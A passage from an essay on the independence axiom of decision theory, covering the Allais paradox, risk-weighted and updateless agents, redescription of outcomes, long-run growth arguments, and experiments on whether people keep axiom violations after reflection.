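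The risk-weighted agent agrees about Omega's bet but violates the general rule in the case of Raiffa's urn. There it prefers the plan with S, even though S would not be the better choice for either colour of ball.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. The rules of conditional probability require a probability to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have after the experiment. No such law applies to the value of a plan, and the risk-weighted leader's values in the Allais succession didn't average in this way. Anyone who says they should is already assuming expected utility. The weaker demand, that the agent's preference before the draw should follow its preferences after it, restates separability and dynamic consistency.

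The lookup tables provide a better argument than the analogy does. Fallenstein assumes that we can never rule out that the genie will face a given problem. Suppose the formula's author gives every problem a nonzero probability and judges formulas by the overall lottery they lead to. The supporting-hyperplane argument then implies that the best formula's choices all fit one utility function. A risk-weighted author would tell the genie to choose A and C, or B and D, but never A and D. The genie would behave as independence requires, even though its author's preferences violate independence.

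But its utilities would depend on which problems the author had expected. If w fell from just above 44% to just below, both of its choices would switch. Fallenstein wants utilities to describe how the person would trade one outcome against another, but these utilities would also reflect the other gambles the person thought they might face.

Fallenstein also has a reply to agents that prefer mixtures, using a parent much like Machina's mother. If only each child's 50% chance mattered, the parent should be as happy to ask the children's old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved as to flip a coin, provided either answer seemed equally likely. Most parents wouldn't be, so they seem to care about how the decision is made. This is a good objection to using such cases as evidence for geometric rationality, but it doesn't affect the risk-weighted agent, which doesn't care about procedures.

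### Many independent bets

Even without independence, an agent that expects to face many gambles has a reason to judge them by their average results. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, fixes a utility function in advance, and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. Under the first, the agent never prefers a gamble with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain. Under the second, the agent values a gamble at nearly its mean if the gamble's standard deviation is small enough compared with its mean.

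Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent bets, all with mean β > 0 and standard deviation at most K. If it accepts them all, the total has mean nβ and standard deviation at most K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean shrinks as n grows, so the agent values the whole collection at nearly nβ. Refusing more than a small share of the bets would lower the mean, and the agent can't value the remaining bets at more than their mean. So when n is large enough, it must accept almost all n bets.

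A commenter gives the example of a bet that costs $1 and has an even chance of paying $2.50. If the risk-weighted agent has utility linear in money, it values collections of these bets as follows.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Value to the risk-weighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | −$0.38 |
| 8 | $2.00 | $0.04 |
| 50 | $12.50 | $7.53 |
| 1,000 | $250.00 | $227.70 |

The agent refuses one bet but accepts eight or more together. To accept them, it has to evaluate them as a group, as an updateless agent does, because it would refuse every bet if it considered each one alone.

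In the Allais tree, the preference switches with even fewer repetitions. Suppose the agent faces several independent trees with a million as the fixed prize, and the utilities of its winnings add up. Always taking S is better than always taking R with two trees (2 against 1.9998), but worse with three (3 against 3.02).

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses an argument of this kind against Buchak. If rational agents are guided by their attitudes to courses of action that extend over time, as many philosophers assume, Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. Thoma thinks dropping the assumption doesn't help Buchak, because we could then no longer take the theory to describe a steady disposition towards risk. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues instead that long-run arguments don't refute theories that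 allow for risk aversion.

The mathematics doesn't rule out Wilkinson's position. A crude maximin agent, which doesn't satisfy Armstrong's second condition, refuses any number of these bets because it might lose them all. Agents that do satisfy the condition may still face a few decisions that are much larger than the rest, or bets that all fail together. Asked whether his conditions prevented money pumps, Armstrong claimed only that they prevented repeated ones. He said an agent that satisfies them would probably still buy health insurance, but not insurance for household appliances.

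The argument also fails when the bets compound. Suppose the agent stakes half its wealth on the same bet each time, so that a win multiplies its wealth by 1.75 and a loss halves it. After 50 rounds, its expected wealth is about 361 times what it started with, but it has only a 24% chance of finishing ahead. If it wins half the rounds, it has less than 4% of its original wealth left. The standard deviation is about 830 times the mean, compared with 0.7 times for 50 bets of fixed size.

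The results would add up again if utility were measured as the logarithm of wealth. Staking half would then have a negative average result in each round, so the argument would no longer favour it. Armstrong acknowledges that the utility function has to be fixed first, since changing it changes every mean and standard deviation. Repetition pushes an agent towards maximising the expectation of a given utility function, but it doesn't determine which function that should be.

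### Problems the agent will never face

An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself needs to consider the problems it might actually meet. If nobody is predicting an updateless agent's choices, its best policy already makes its choices in those problems fit one utility function, so the agent gains nothing by adopting an ordering that satisfies independence. The remaining disagreement is about whether its choices in problems to which it assigns zero probability must agree with the choices it actually makes.

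The essay *coherent care* treats a decision theory as a design for a procedure and discounts complaints about situations that the procedure could never encounter. Suppose a story says that smoking is strong evidence of a hidden disease, but an agent's decision theory would make it smoke in any case. The story's statistics can't be true of agents like this one, so the story can't count against their theory. This principle doesn't excuse the Allais pattern, because an agent that takes A over B could have faced C and D instead.

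The essay also says that an agent is essentially a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so its parts shouldn't work against each other. Under one test it considers, a procedure passes if no change to it would be better from the standpoint of one decision without being worse from the standpoint of another. This is a possible answer to Nesov's request for a principle of coherence. The risk-weighted agent's policy of taking S passes, because switching to R would be better after a white ball but worse before the draw. The test compares decisions within one problem, so it doesn't require an agent's choices to agree across separate problems.

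We should arguably be able to infer from an agent's preferences what it would do if its options were different, since otherwise it is hard to see what makes them preferences. The risk-weighted agent meets this requirement. It chooses A when it is sure of facing the first Allais problem and D when it is sure of facing the second, and both choices follow from the same utilities and the same r. Independence also requires that both choices maximise the expectation of a single utility function. Fallenstein would require this because an agent can steer only towards outcomes, and a probability is not an outcome. Buchak would reply that an agent can also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities. The fact that the agent chooses only once doesn't settle whether Fallenstein or Buchak is right.

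## Whether describing outcomes more fully removes the violation

Some defenders of independence doubt that anyone with Allais's preferences has violated it. Getting nothing from lottery B may be worse for the agent than getting nothing from lottery D, because choosing B meant giving up a sure million. If these are two different outcomes, B and D don't contain the same gamble R, so independence no longer connects the two choices.

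Redescribing outcomes like this is sometimes plainly right. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered three slices, she takes the middle-sized one, but when the largest is missing, she takes the smaller of the two that remain. Her preference between those two slices seems to reverse only if the description of the outcomes leaves out politeness.

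### The parent and the coin

The usual test case is Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat than give it outright to either one. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to Peter Diamond in 1967 and Machina in 1989, and finds that even very weak requirements that people's chances be fair conflict with independence. The conflict arises if outcomes record only who gets the treat.

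Fallenstein would also include how the mother decided in the description of each outcome. Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to giving Abbie the treat outright and 1.005 to giving it to Ben outright, and deciding by a fair toss adds 0.01 in either case. Tossing is then worth 1.0125, so she prefers it to choosing Ben outright. This doesn't violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts. She will also accept the result. If the coin selects Abbie, letting her have the treat is worth 1.01, more than the 1.005 from overruling the coin in Ben's favour.

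This fits Fallenstein's view that a probability is not an outcome. The mother can care about having tossed a coin, but not about the 50% chance itself.

In *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), the pseudonymous Academian calls this the most natural fix but worries that it undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the chances come from. Academian instead defends the theorem by reading "preference" as strong preference. An agent strongly prefers one option to another only if it would give up some chance of something important to get the preferred option. The mother can like the toss better and still count as indifferent, as long as she wouldn't, to have the toss, accept, say, a 2% chance that neither child gets the treat.

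This defence may work for the mother, but it doesn't cover the Allais pattern. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the defence only excuses violations too slight to matter, and the risk-weighted agent's preferences are stronger than that. The agent would still choose A over B if A had a 0.4% chance of paying nothing, and D over C if D's chance of 5 million fell from 10% to 8%.

### Disappointment in the Allais tree

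Thornley redescribes the Allais choices in a comment under the same essay. He thinks it can be rational to choose A and D if getting nothing would be extra disappointing when there was only a 1% chance of it. But getting nothing and being extra disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so these preferences satisfy independence.

To apply this to the Allais tree, keep the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and add the outcome "nothing, after refusing a sure million", with a utility of −x. Lottery A is still worth 1. Lottery B is worth

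0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × (−x) = 1.09 − 0.01x,

so an expected utility maximiser chooses A over B exactly when x is greater than 9. Neither C nor D involves refusing a sure million, so the agent values them at 0.11 and 0.20 and chooses D.

Now suppose the fixed prize is a million and the agent draws a white ball. S is worth 1, and R is worth

(10/11) × 2 + (1/11) × (−x) = (20 − x)/11.

This is less than 1 exactly when x is greater than 9. The agent therefore takes S under the same condition that made it plan to take S, so it can judge the choice afresh and still follow its plan, without needing McClennen's resolve.

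An x above 9 is a lot of disappointment, since it makes winning nothing worse by more than nine times the utility gained from winning a million. But if 5 million has a utility of only 1.2, any x above 1 is enough.

Baccelli and Mongin complain that redescriptions of this kind are often incomplete. A person who would regret missing a million might also regret missing 5 million. Suppose an agent that takes the safe option loses y whenever it learns that the gamble would have paid 5 million. A is then worth 1 − 0.10y, and the agent prefers it to B only if x exceeds 9 + 10y.

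### The price of the fuller description

With x = 10 and y = 0, the agent values its options as follows.

| Problem | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| One-off choice between A and B | 1 | 0.99 |
| Tree with a fixed prize of 1 million | 1 | 0.99 |
| One-off choice between C and D | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Tree with a fixed prize of nothing | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last two problems offer the same amounts of money with the same probabilities, but the agent chooses differently in them. In the tree, the agent can take a sure million after a white ball is drawn, so choosing R at that point risks ending up with nothing after refusing the million. A tree and a one-off lottery with the same monetary odds are therefore no longer equivalent.

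A dealer can profit from this. Suppose the agent holds lottery D, and the dealer threatens to offer a free exchange of R for S if the ball is white. The agent can pay 0.005 in advance to prevent the offer. If it doesn't pay, it will either accept the exchange, which amounts to holding C, worth 0.11, or turn down a sure million, which reduces the value of D to 0.10. Paying leaves it with 0.195, so it pays.

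Describing outcomes more fully doesn't stop the agent from losing money. In monetary terms this is Gustafsson's pump again, because the agent could have kept D for free by ignoring the dealer. But under the fuller description it couldn't have, because the offer itself would have made one of the agent's possible outcomes worse. Someone who judges the agent by its own values therefore shouldn't call the payment a sure loss.

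Whether the agent is reflectively stable depends on what x measures. If x measures an unpleasant feeling, an agent that could rewrite itself should remove its capacity for that feeling. In the tree with a million as the fixed prize, it could then take R for a prospect worth 1.09 instead of 1. It would choose B and D from then on, so the Allais pattern would disappear. If the agent instead objects to having refused a sure million, whether or not it feels anything, changing its feelings wouldn't help. That agent can keep the Allais pattern and has no reason to rewrite itself.

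A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* suggests separating feelings from other concerns by giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the outcome. If people still chose A and D, disappointment couldn't explain it. One reader answered that they would still choose A and D, but partly because the charity they had in mind badly needed the first million. Because that reason concerns the value of money, the answer is only weak evidence about the role of disappointment.

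### Whether the axiom still forbids anything

The obvious objection is that describing outcomes more fully can reconcile any behaviour with expected utility. If an agent's ordering of lotteries has a numerical index V, and each outcome records which lottery the prize came from, we can give every prize from lottery L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then V(L), so the agent maximises expected utility.

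For the risk-weighted agent, this means that nothing from B, 1 million from B and 5 million from B all have a utility of 0.9901. These utilities are absurd, but they satisfy the axiom. Baccelli and Mongin quote two early statements of this worry, Raiffa's complaint in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero" and Tversky's warning in 1975 that, without limits on redescription, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

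One response is to keep the simple expected utility rule and look for constraints on the utility function. Schwarz favours this approach, and cites work by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that restates Buchak's model in this form. He also reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and he grants that they may be right.

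The philosopher John Broome restricts the outcomes instead. On his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness could justify distinguishing the guest's slices of cake, and real disappointment two ways of getting nothing. The principle rules out the trick with V(L) unless someone can explain why a million from one lottery is better than the same million from another.

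This gives the axiom some content, but only after we have decided which preferences are reasonable. Broome uses this against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, which accepts any coherent set of preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks the view survives, because standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent.

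The philosopher James Dreier objects that Broome's principle can excuse agents it shouldn't. Some unusual preference could make an agent's choices consistent, but if the agent doesn't have that preference, the violation may be real. This suggests distinguishing outcomes only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favour this principle over Broome's, though they doubt that one could apply it by questioning people. Someone who chose A may well say that she would have regretted choosing B, but it doesn't follow that she distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does.

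The risk-weighted agent raises no such uncertainty, because we stipulated that it cares only about prizes and their probabilities. So it is indifferent between getting nothing from B and getting nothing from D, and it violates independence by the test of actual preferences. Broome could still call its preferences unreasonable, but he couldn't say that they satisfied the axiom all along.

### Regret and disappointment as theories

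Baccelli and Mongin propose a harder test for redescriptions. A defender should use a general theory of a feeling and see what it implies, instead of adding that feeling to one awkward outcome. They run the test on a version of the Allais choices in which a single draw from 100 numbered balls determines the payoffs of all four lotteries. Balls 1 to 10 pay 5 million under B and D, and ball 11 pays nothing under either. A pays a million on every ball, and C pays a million on balls 1 to 11.

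Regret compares what the agent got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. If ball 11 comes up, an agent that chose B or D has missed a million. The regrets match for every other ball too, so an agent that minimises its greatest possible regret can't choose both A and D. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory allows the pattern, but only by assuming that separate draws settle the two lotteries. The outcome "nothing, after refusing a *sure* million" goes beyond ordinary regret because it depends on what balls 12 to 100 would have paid.

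An agent is disappointed when it gets less than it expected from the option it chose. The average payment is 1.39 million from B and 0.5 million from D, so getting nothing is more disappointing after choosing B. David Bell's theory, which subtracts disappointment from utility, can produce the Allais pattern. But in this theory, the disappointment from drawing one ball depends on the prizes for the other balls. The theory therefore violates the *sure-thing principle*, the counterpart of independence for choices that specify which events lead to which prizes.

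Baccelli and Mongin conclude that these theories can preserve the principle or explain Allais's preferences, but not both. A defender could reply that disappointment belongs in the outcomes, and that the principle applies only to full outcomes. This reply is consistent, but B and D then share no outcome on ball 11, so the principle doesn't apply to the pair. It permits choosing A and D but provides no reason to.

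### Outcomes that can't be moved

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also requires an ordering of every lottery over the outcomes, so it must be possible for any outcome to have any probability. This isn't always possible when the description of an outcome includes its history. For example, "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be certain, because a toss that was certain to favour Ben wouldn't be fair.

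The same problem affects the Allais tree. No single menu can offer both "nothing" and "nothing, after refusing a sure million", because getting nothing means having refused a sure million exactly when the menu includes one. The agent can therefore never choose directly between the two outcomes whose difference in utility is x. One can still estimate x by comparing choices like A over B with choices like D over C, but only by assuming that the million and the 5 million are the same outcomes in both, an assumption the theorem doesn't supply.

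Academian recommends a theory by Ethan Bolker that avoids the problem, though it doesn't pin down utilities as precisely. Jeffrey's closely related theory gives utilities to acts as well as outcomes. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the utility of an act A is then an average over the possible states S₁, S₂ and so on:

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + U(A and S₂) × P(S₂ given A) + …

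The utility of taking R is 10/11 of the utility of taking it and winning, plus 1/11 of the utility of taking it and getting nothing. This equation doesn't require anyone to imagine getting the second outcome in another lottery, but someone who chooses A and D can satisfy it as easily as someone who chooses A and C.

Describing outcomes more fully also brings back Schwarz's doubt about whether the decision trees used by Hammond and Gustafsson exist. A defender of independence who answers the Allais paradox by including the whole history in the outcome can't then use Hammond's and Gustafsson's arguments to show why the agent should obey independence.

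### The dispute about long-run growth

Ergodicity economics raises the same issue about outcomes. *On The Independence Axiom* presents it as a principled way of violating independence. To maximise long-run growth, the agent uses the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and wealth itself when they are fixed sums. According to the essay, the agent's preference between two gambles can reverse when a component they share is changed from one kind of process to the other.

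Suppose an agent with $100 can repeatedly stake everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its average wealth grows by 5% a round, reaching about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But a win and a loss multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its median wealth after 100 rounds is about 52 cents. An agent that maximises long-run growth refuses this bet. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth also refuses it, and that agent satisfies independence.

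One commenter argued that a fixed logarithmic utility would explain the growth maximiser's other choices too, because the logarithm is nearly linear for bets that are small relative to wealth. The author replied that the two rules differ when gains and losses are fixed sums.

The author is right about this. Suppose each toss wins $50 or loses $40, whatever the agent's wealth. Under the growth rule, the agent now accepts, since the average gain is $5 a round. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses a single such bet unless it has more than $200. But the commenter had a good answer, which was that ignoring risk on large bets is a poor way to make wealth grow. An agent that starts with $100 and accepts every one of these bets has a better than even chance of eventually running out of money.

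The example also shows that the disagreement isn't really about independence, which is a condition on an ordering of lotteries over final wealth. The growth rule doesn't give such an ordering. After one toss, the agent has either $150 or $60, whether the bet is proportional or fixed, but under the growth rule the agent refuses this lottery if the bet is proportional and accepts it if the bet is fixed. The author accepts that the agent cares about both the process and the final wealth, but resists counting the process as part of the outcome because the agent would then fit expected utility "by definition".

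But a fuller description is easy to justify here. If the agent will go on betting, having $60 gives it different prospects when future gains depend on current wealth than when they don't. That is an ordinary reason to care about the difference, so Broome's principle would allow the fuller description. If the betting stops after one toss, that reason disappears, and it is hard to see why the agent should still treat the two bets differently.

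Another commenter thinks the growth rule violates completeness, since no single transformation works for both kinds of process. The author answers that one applies a different transformation to each. This doesn't explain how to compare a gain in the logarithm of wealth with a gain in dollars. Without a way to convert between the two, the agent can't rank every pair of lotteries.

The process alone also doesn't determine what an agent should want. A third commenter imagines someone who has one dollar, wants something that costs two, and has no other way to get the money. The compounding bet would shrink his wealth in the long run, but two wins in a row would give him $2.25, so he should take it. The commenters have the stronger argument. The growth rule agrees with expected logarithmic utility wherever it clearly ranks lotteries. Where it departs from that, it hasn't yet supplied the complete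 ordering an agent needs in order to violate only independence.

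## Whether people keep their violations after reflection

The statistician Leonard Savage defended independence, but when he first considered Allais's problem, he made the choices that violate it. He changed his mind after thinking the problem through, and *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his remark that he had "corrected an error". If most people react as Savage did, the Allais pattern looks more like a mistake than a considered attitude to risk. Defenders of independence can't blame carelessness, though, if people understand that their choices violate it and still keep them. Neither result would settle which side is right, because people can reflect and still keep a mistaken preference or give up a reasonable one.

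In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon ran one of the first experiments on whether people keep their violations of choice axioms after reflection, discussing several axioms with participants in a free-form way. As Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) explain in *Reconsidering mistakes*, his work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct choices that violate it. But early studies of this kind were small, and experimenters often guided the discussion, so some participants may have changed their answers to please them.

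By contrast, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that their participants kept violating independence after seeing arguments for it. However, the study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test to modern standards in 2024 and 2025, and their participants also often kept their choices.

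### Handing a choice to a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck studied whether people accept an axiom in general and what they do when their own choices conflict with it. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and presented six axioms as rules about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the independence rule, someone who chose X over Y would also get a mixture containing X instead of the matching mixture containing Y. For each rule, participants could either let the experimenters apply it to a later choice or make that choice themselves.

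Most participants (83%) accepted the rule for independence. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the succession setups in the theorem about reflectively stable agents, because participants hand a choice to a procedure that always obeys independence before they know which lotteries will come up. But they gave up only one small choice, and they couldn't hand it to a procedure that followed their own plans. Nielsen and Rehbeck also note that someone who thought the rule was usually right might accept it just to save effort.

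The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Three-quarters of those who had accepted the independence rule broke it at least once. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule to check whether people would accept any rule they saw. Under reversed independence, someone who prefers X to Y gets the mixture containing Y. Only 14% of participants accepted this reversed rule. In a follow-up with 500 people online, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its reverse.

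| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main result, which pools all six axioms, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13%. The researchers take this as a sign that many violations are mistakes. The results for independence alone are much less favourable to the axiom. In the laboratory, participants sided with the rule about twice as often as with their lottery choices, but left nearly half of the conflicts unresolved.

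The online results are a bigger problem for the idea that people recognise violations of independence as mistakes. Participants were just as likely to change their lotteries to fit the reversed rule, which nobody has a good reason to follow. Some may have felt bound by whatever rule they had accepted, or may not have understood it. But people who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to accept the reversed rule, so the two groups being compared may have differed in more than the rule they accepted.

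The online participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their lotteries in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%, so they did not favor the axiom over their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the link between scores and revisions is only a correlation and could have several explanations.

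Fatigue may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version of the experiment where participants paid $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data, accounting for each person having made several choices. They found that, when revising their choices, participants favoured the genuine rule over its reverse for only two of the six axioms. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option the person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice. They found no such difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online.

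Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may be rejecting independence, which would fit Slovic and Tversky's result, or that the axiom may be too complicated for people to see that they have violated it. The difference matters because someone who doesn't see a conflict hasn't endorsed one side of it. Confusion may be common. In the researchers' own online experiment, 51% of 451 people accepted the reverse of the rule on removing options, under which the person switches to an option they had just passed over.

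### The Bayreuth experiment

Herweg, an economist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues tested whether Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the axioms look too attractive. The design showed people the axioms alongside absurd rules, which might have made the axioms more appealing, and called them "decision rules", which might have suggested that they were correct. It also let people revise their violations of a rule only if they had accepted that rule, so the results on revision left out those who had rejected it.

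The new experiment took place in Bonn in November 2022. Herweg and colleagues removed the reversed rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let all participants revise every choice relevant to an axiom, whether or not they had violated it. Most participants saw which numbers in a random draw would produce each prize, so they could see when they might regret a choice.

The experiment covered four axioms but not the full independence axiom. *First-order stochastic dominance* requires choosing one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amount. *Consistency* requires treating two lotteries alike if they have the same prizes and probabilities. The other two were transitivity and *branch independence*, which says that if two lotteries have the same chance of paying some amount, changing that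 amount in both shouldn't change which one a person prefers.

The Allais pattern violates the part of the independence axiom called branch independence. In one of the experiment's problems, participants chose between €15 for sure and a lottery with a 30% chance of €24, a 50% chance of €15 and a 20% chance of nothing. Replacing a 50% chance of €15 with nothing in both options leaves a choice between a 50% chance of €15 and a 30% chance of €24. Someone who takes the sure €15 in the first choice and the 30% chance of €24 in the second violates branch independence.

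The main results come from 237 people.

| Axiom | Accepted at first | Violated at least once | Intentional share of clear violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person still made it at the end and didn't want the rule to choose for them, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and did want the rule to choose. By these definitions, 58 people violated branch independence intentionally and 6 did so by mistake. Another 31 violated it at first, but their later answers fitted neither definition.

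In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, 82% of participants accepted branch independence, compared with 40% here. The two teams explained the axiom differently, so removing the absurd rules may not account for the whole drop. But since changes like these can halve the share of people who accept an axiom, a high acceptance rate in one experiment is weak evidence that people are committed to it.

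Herweg and colleagues report in their abstract that 52% of subjects rejected the normative value of the axioms, meaning that they intentionally violated at least one of the four. That is 52% of the 107 people they could classify clearly, or about 55 people, which is 23% of the 237. Only about half of those 55 had violated branch independence. Some of the others had intentionally violated transitivity, so they don't have the complete ordering of lotteries that critics of independence usually want to keep.

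The classification also makes it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A violation counts as intentional if the person declined the rule, broke it and did nothing afterwards, but it counts as a mistake only if the person went back and corrected it. Participants kept their original view of the rule in about 90% of cases, so tiredness or indifference could have produced many of the violations labeled intentional. People may also decline a rule only because they like to make their own choices.

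Herweg and colleagues answer the worry about fatigue by pointing out that in 29% of intentional violations, across all four axioms, people had accepted the axiom but withdrew their support after seeing how it conflicted with their choices. These cases are the best evidence in the experiment that some people reject an axiom after thinking about it. Among people who had accepted branch independence at the start, 62.5% of clear violations were still intentional, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

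Regret could also explain the violations. Violations caused by regret would differ from the risk-weighted agent's, which depend only on prizes and their probabilities. To test how much the display mattered, the researchers showed another 112 people only the amounts and their probabilities. In this group, 47% violated branch independence, and 86.5% of the clear violations were intentional. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on showing people what they might regret.

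### What the payments assume

Both teams paid each laboratory participant for one randomly chosen decision. Harrison and Swarthout (2012), in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, object that this method itself relies on a form of independence. It assumes that people answer each question as if it were the only one, although the whole session is a single large lottery. They compared people who were paid for one of 30 choices with people who made only one choice and were paid for it. The two methods gave different estimates of people's attitudes to risk. People who made only one choice still seemed to transform probabilities, as the risk-weighted agent does, so the payment method can't fully explain the violations.

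Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that the assumption behind the payments concerns two-stage lotteries, while their participants compared one-stage lotteries. Someone who doesn't accept reduction can satisfy independence for two-stage lotteries and violate it for one-stage lotteries.

The objection matters most for people who plan the whole session at once. The risk-weighted agent doesn't show the Allais pattern when it plans for both problems together, so these experiments probably miss violators who follow a plan and mainly detect those who judge each question separately.

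The problems that researchers choose also affect which violations they find. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (Jain and Nielsen, 2024), participants compared a certain $20 with lotteries over $10, $20 and $30 whose probabilities evenly covered the possible combinations, and then compared mixtures of the same options. People who preferred the certain $20 violated independence 15% of the time, while people who preferred the risky lottery did so almost 40% of the time, usually by becoming more cautious once neither option was certain. This is the opposite of the attraction to certainty that Allais described. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² shows neither pattern when the options are mixed with the worst outcome, so evidence that people keep some violations of independence after reflection doesn't necessarily support that agent's ordering.

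### Choosing before and after a chance event

None of these experiments shows how people handle a conflict between a plan and a later choice. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden split independence into separate principles about choice over time and gave different groups different versions of the same problem. People who committed themselves before a chance event chose differently from those who chose after it. This difference violates dynamic consistency, which the researchers called *timing independence*, and is evidence against the idea that people generally choose resolutely.

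An experimenter can't tell from a change in choice alone whether the person had foreseen it. In the Allais tree with a million as the fixed prize, naive and sophisticated people with the risk-weighted ordering both take R after a white ball is drawn. They differ only before the draw, when the naive person values the tree more highly. The experimenter therefore needs to know how much people value the tree before the draw as well as how they choose.

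John Hey and Gianna Lotito collected both kinds of data for *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009). They found that most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. If this is typical, few people reason like the agent in Gustafsson's pump. The resolute participants also suggest that some people can carry out a plan without a contract or other outside commitment.

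Hey and Lotito observed how people dealt with conflicts between their plans and later choices, but didn't offer them a different way of choosing, so a naive participant who abandoned a plan was not choosing to be naive. An agent that could rewrite itself could change how it chooses, and might do so even if it had previously behaved like these participants.
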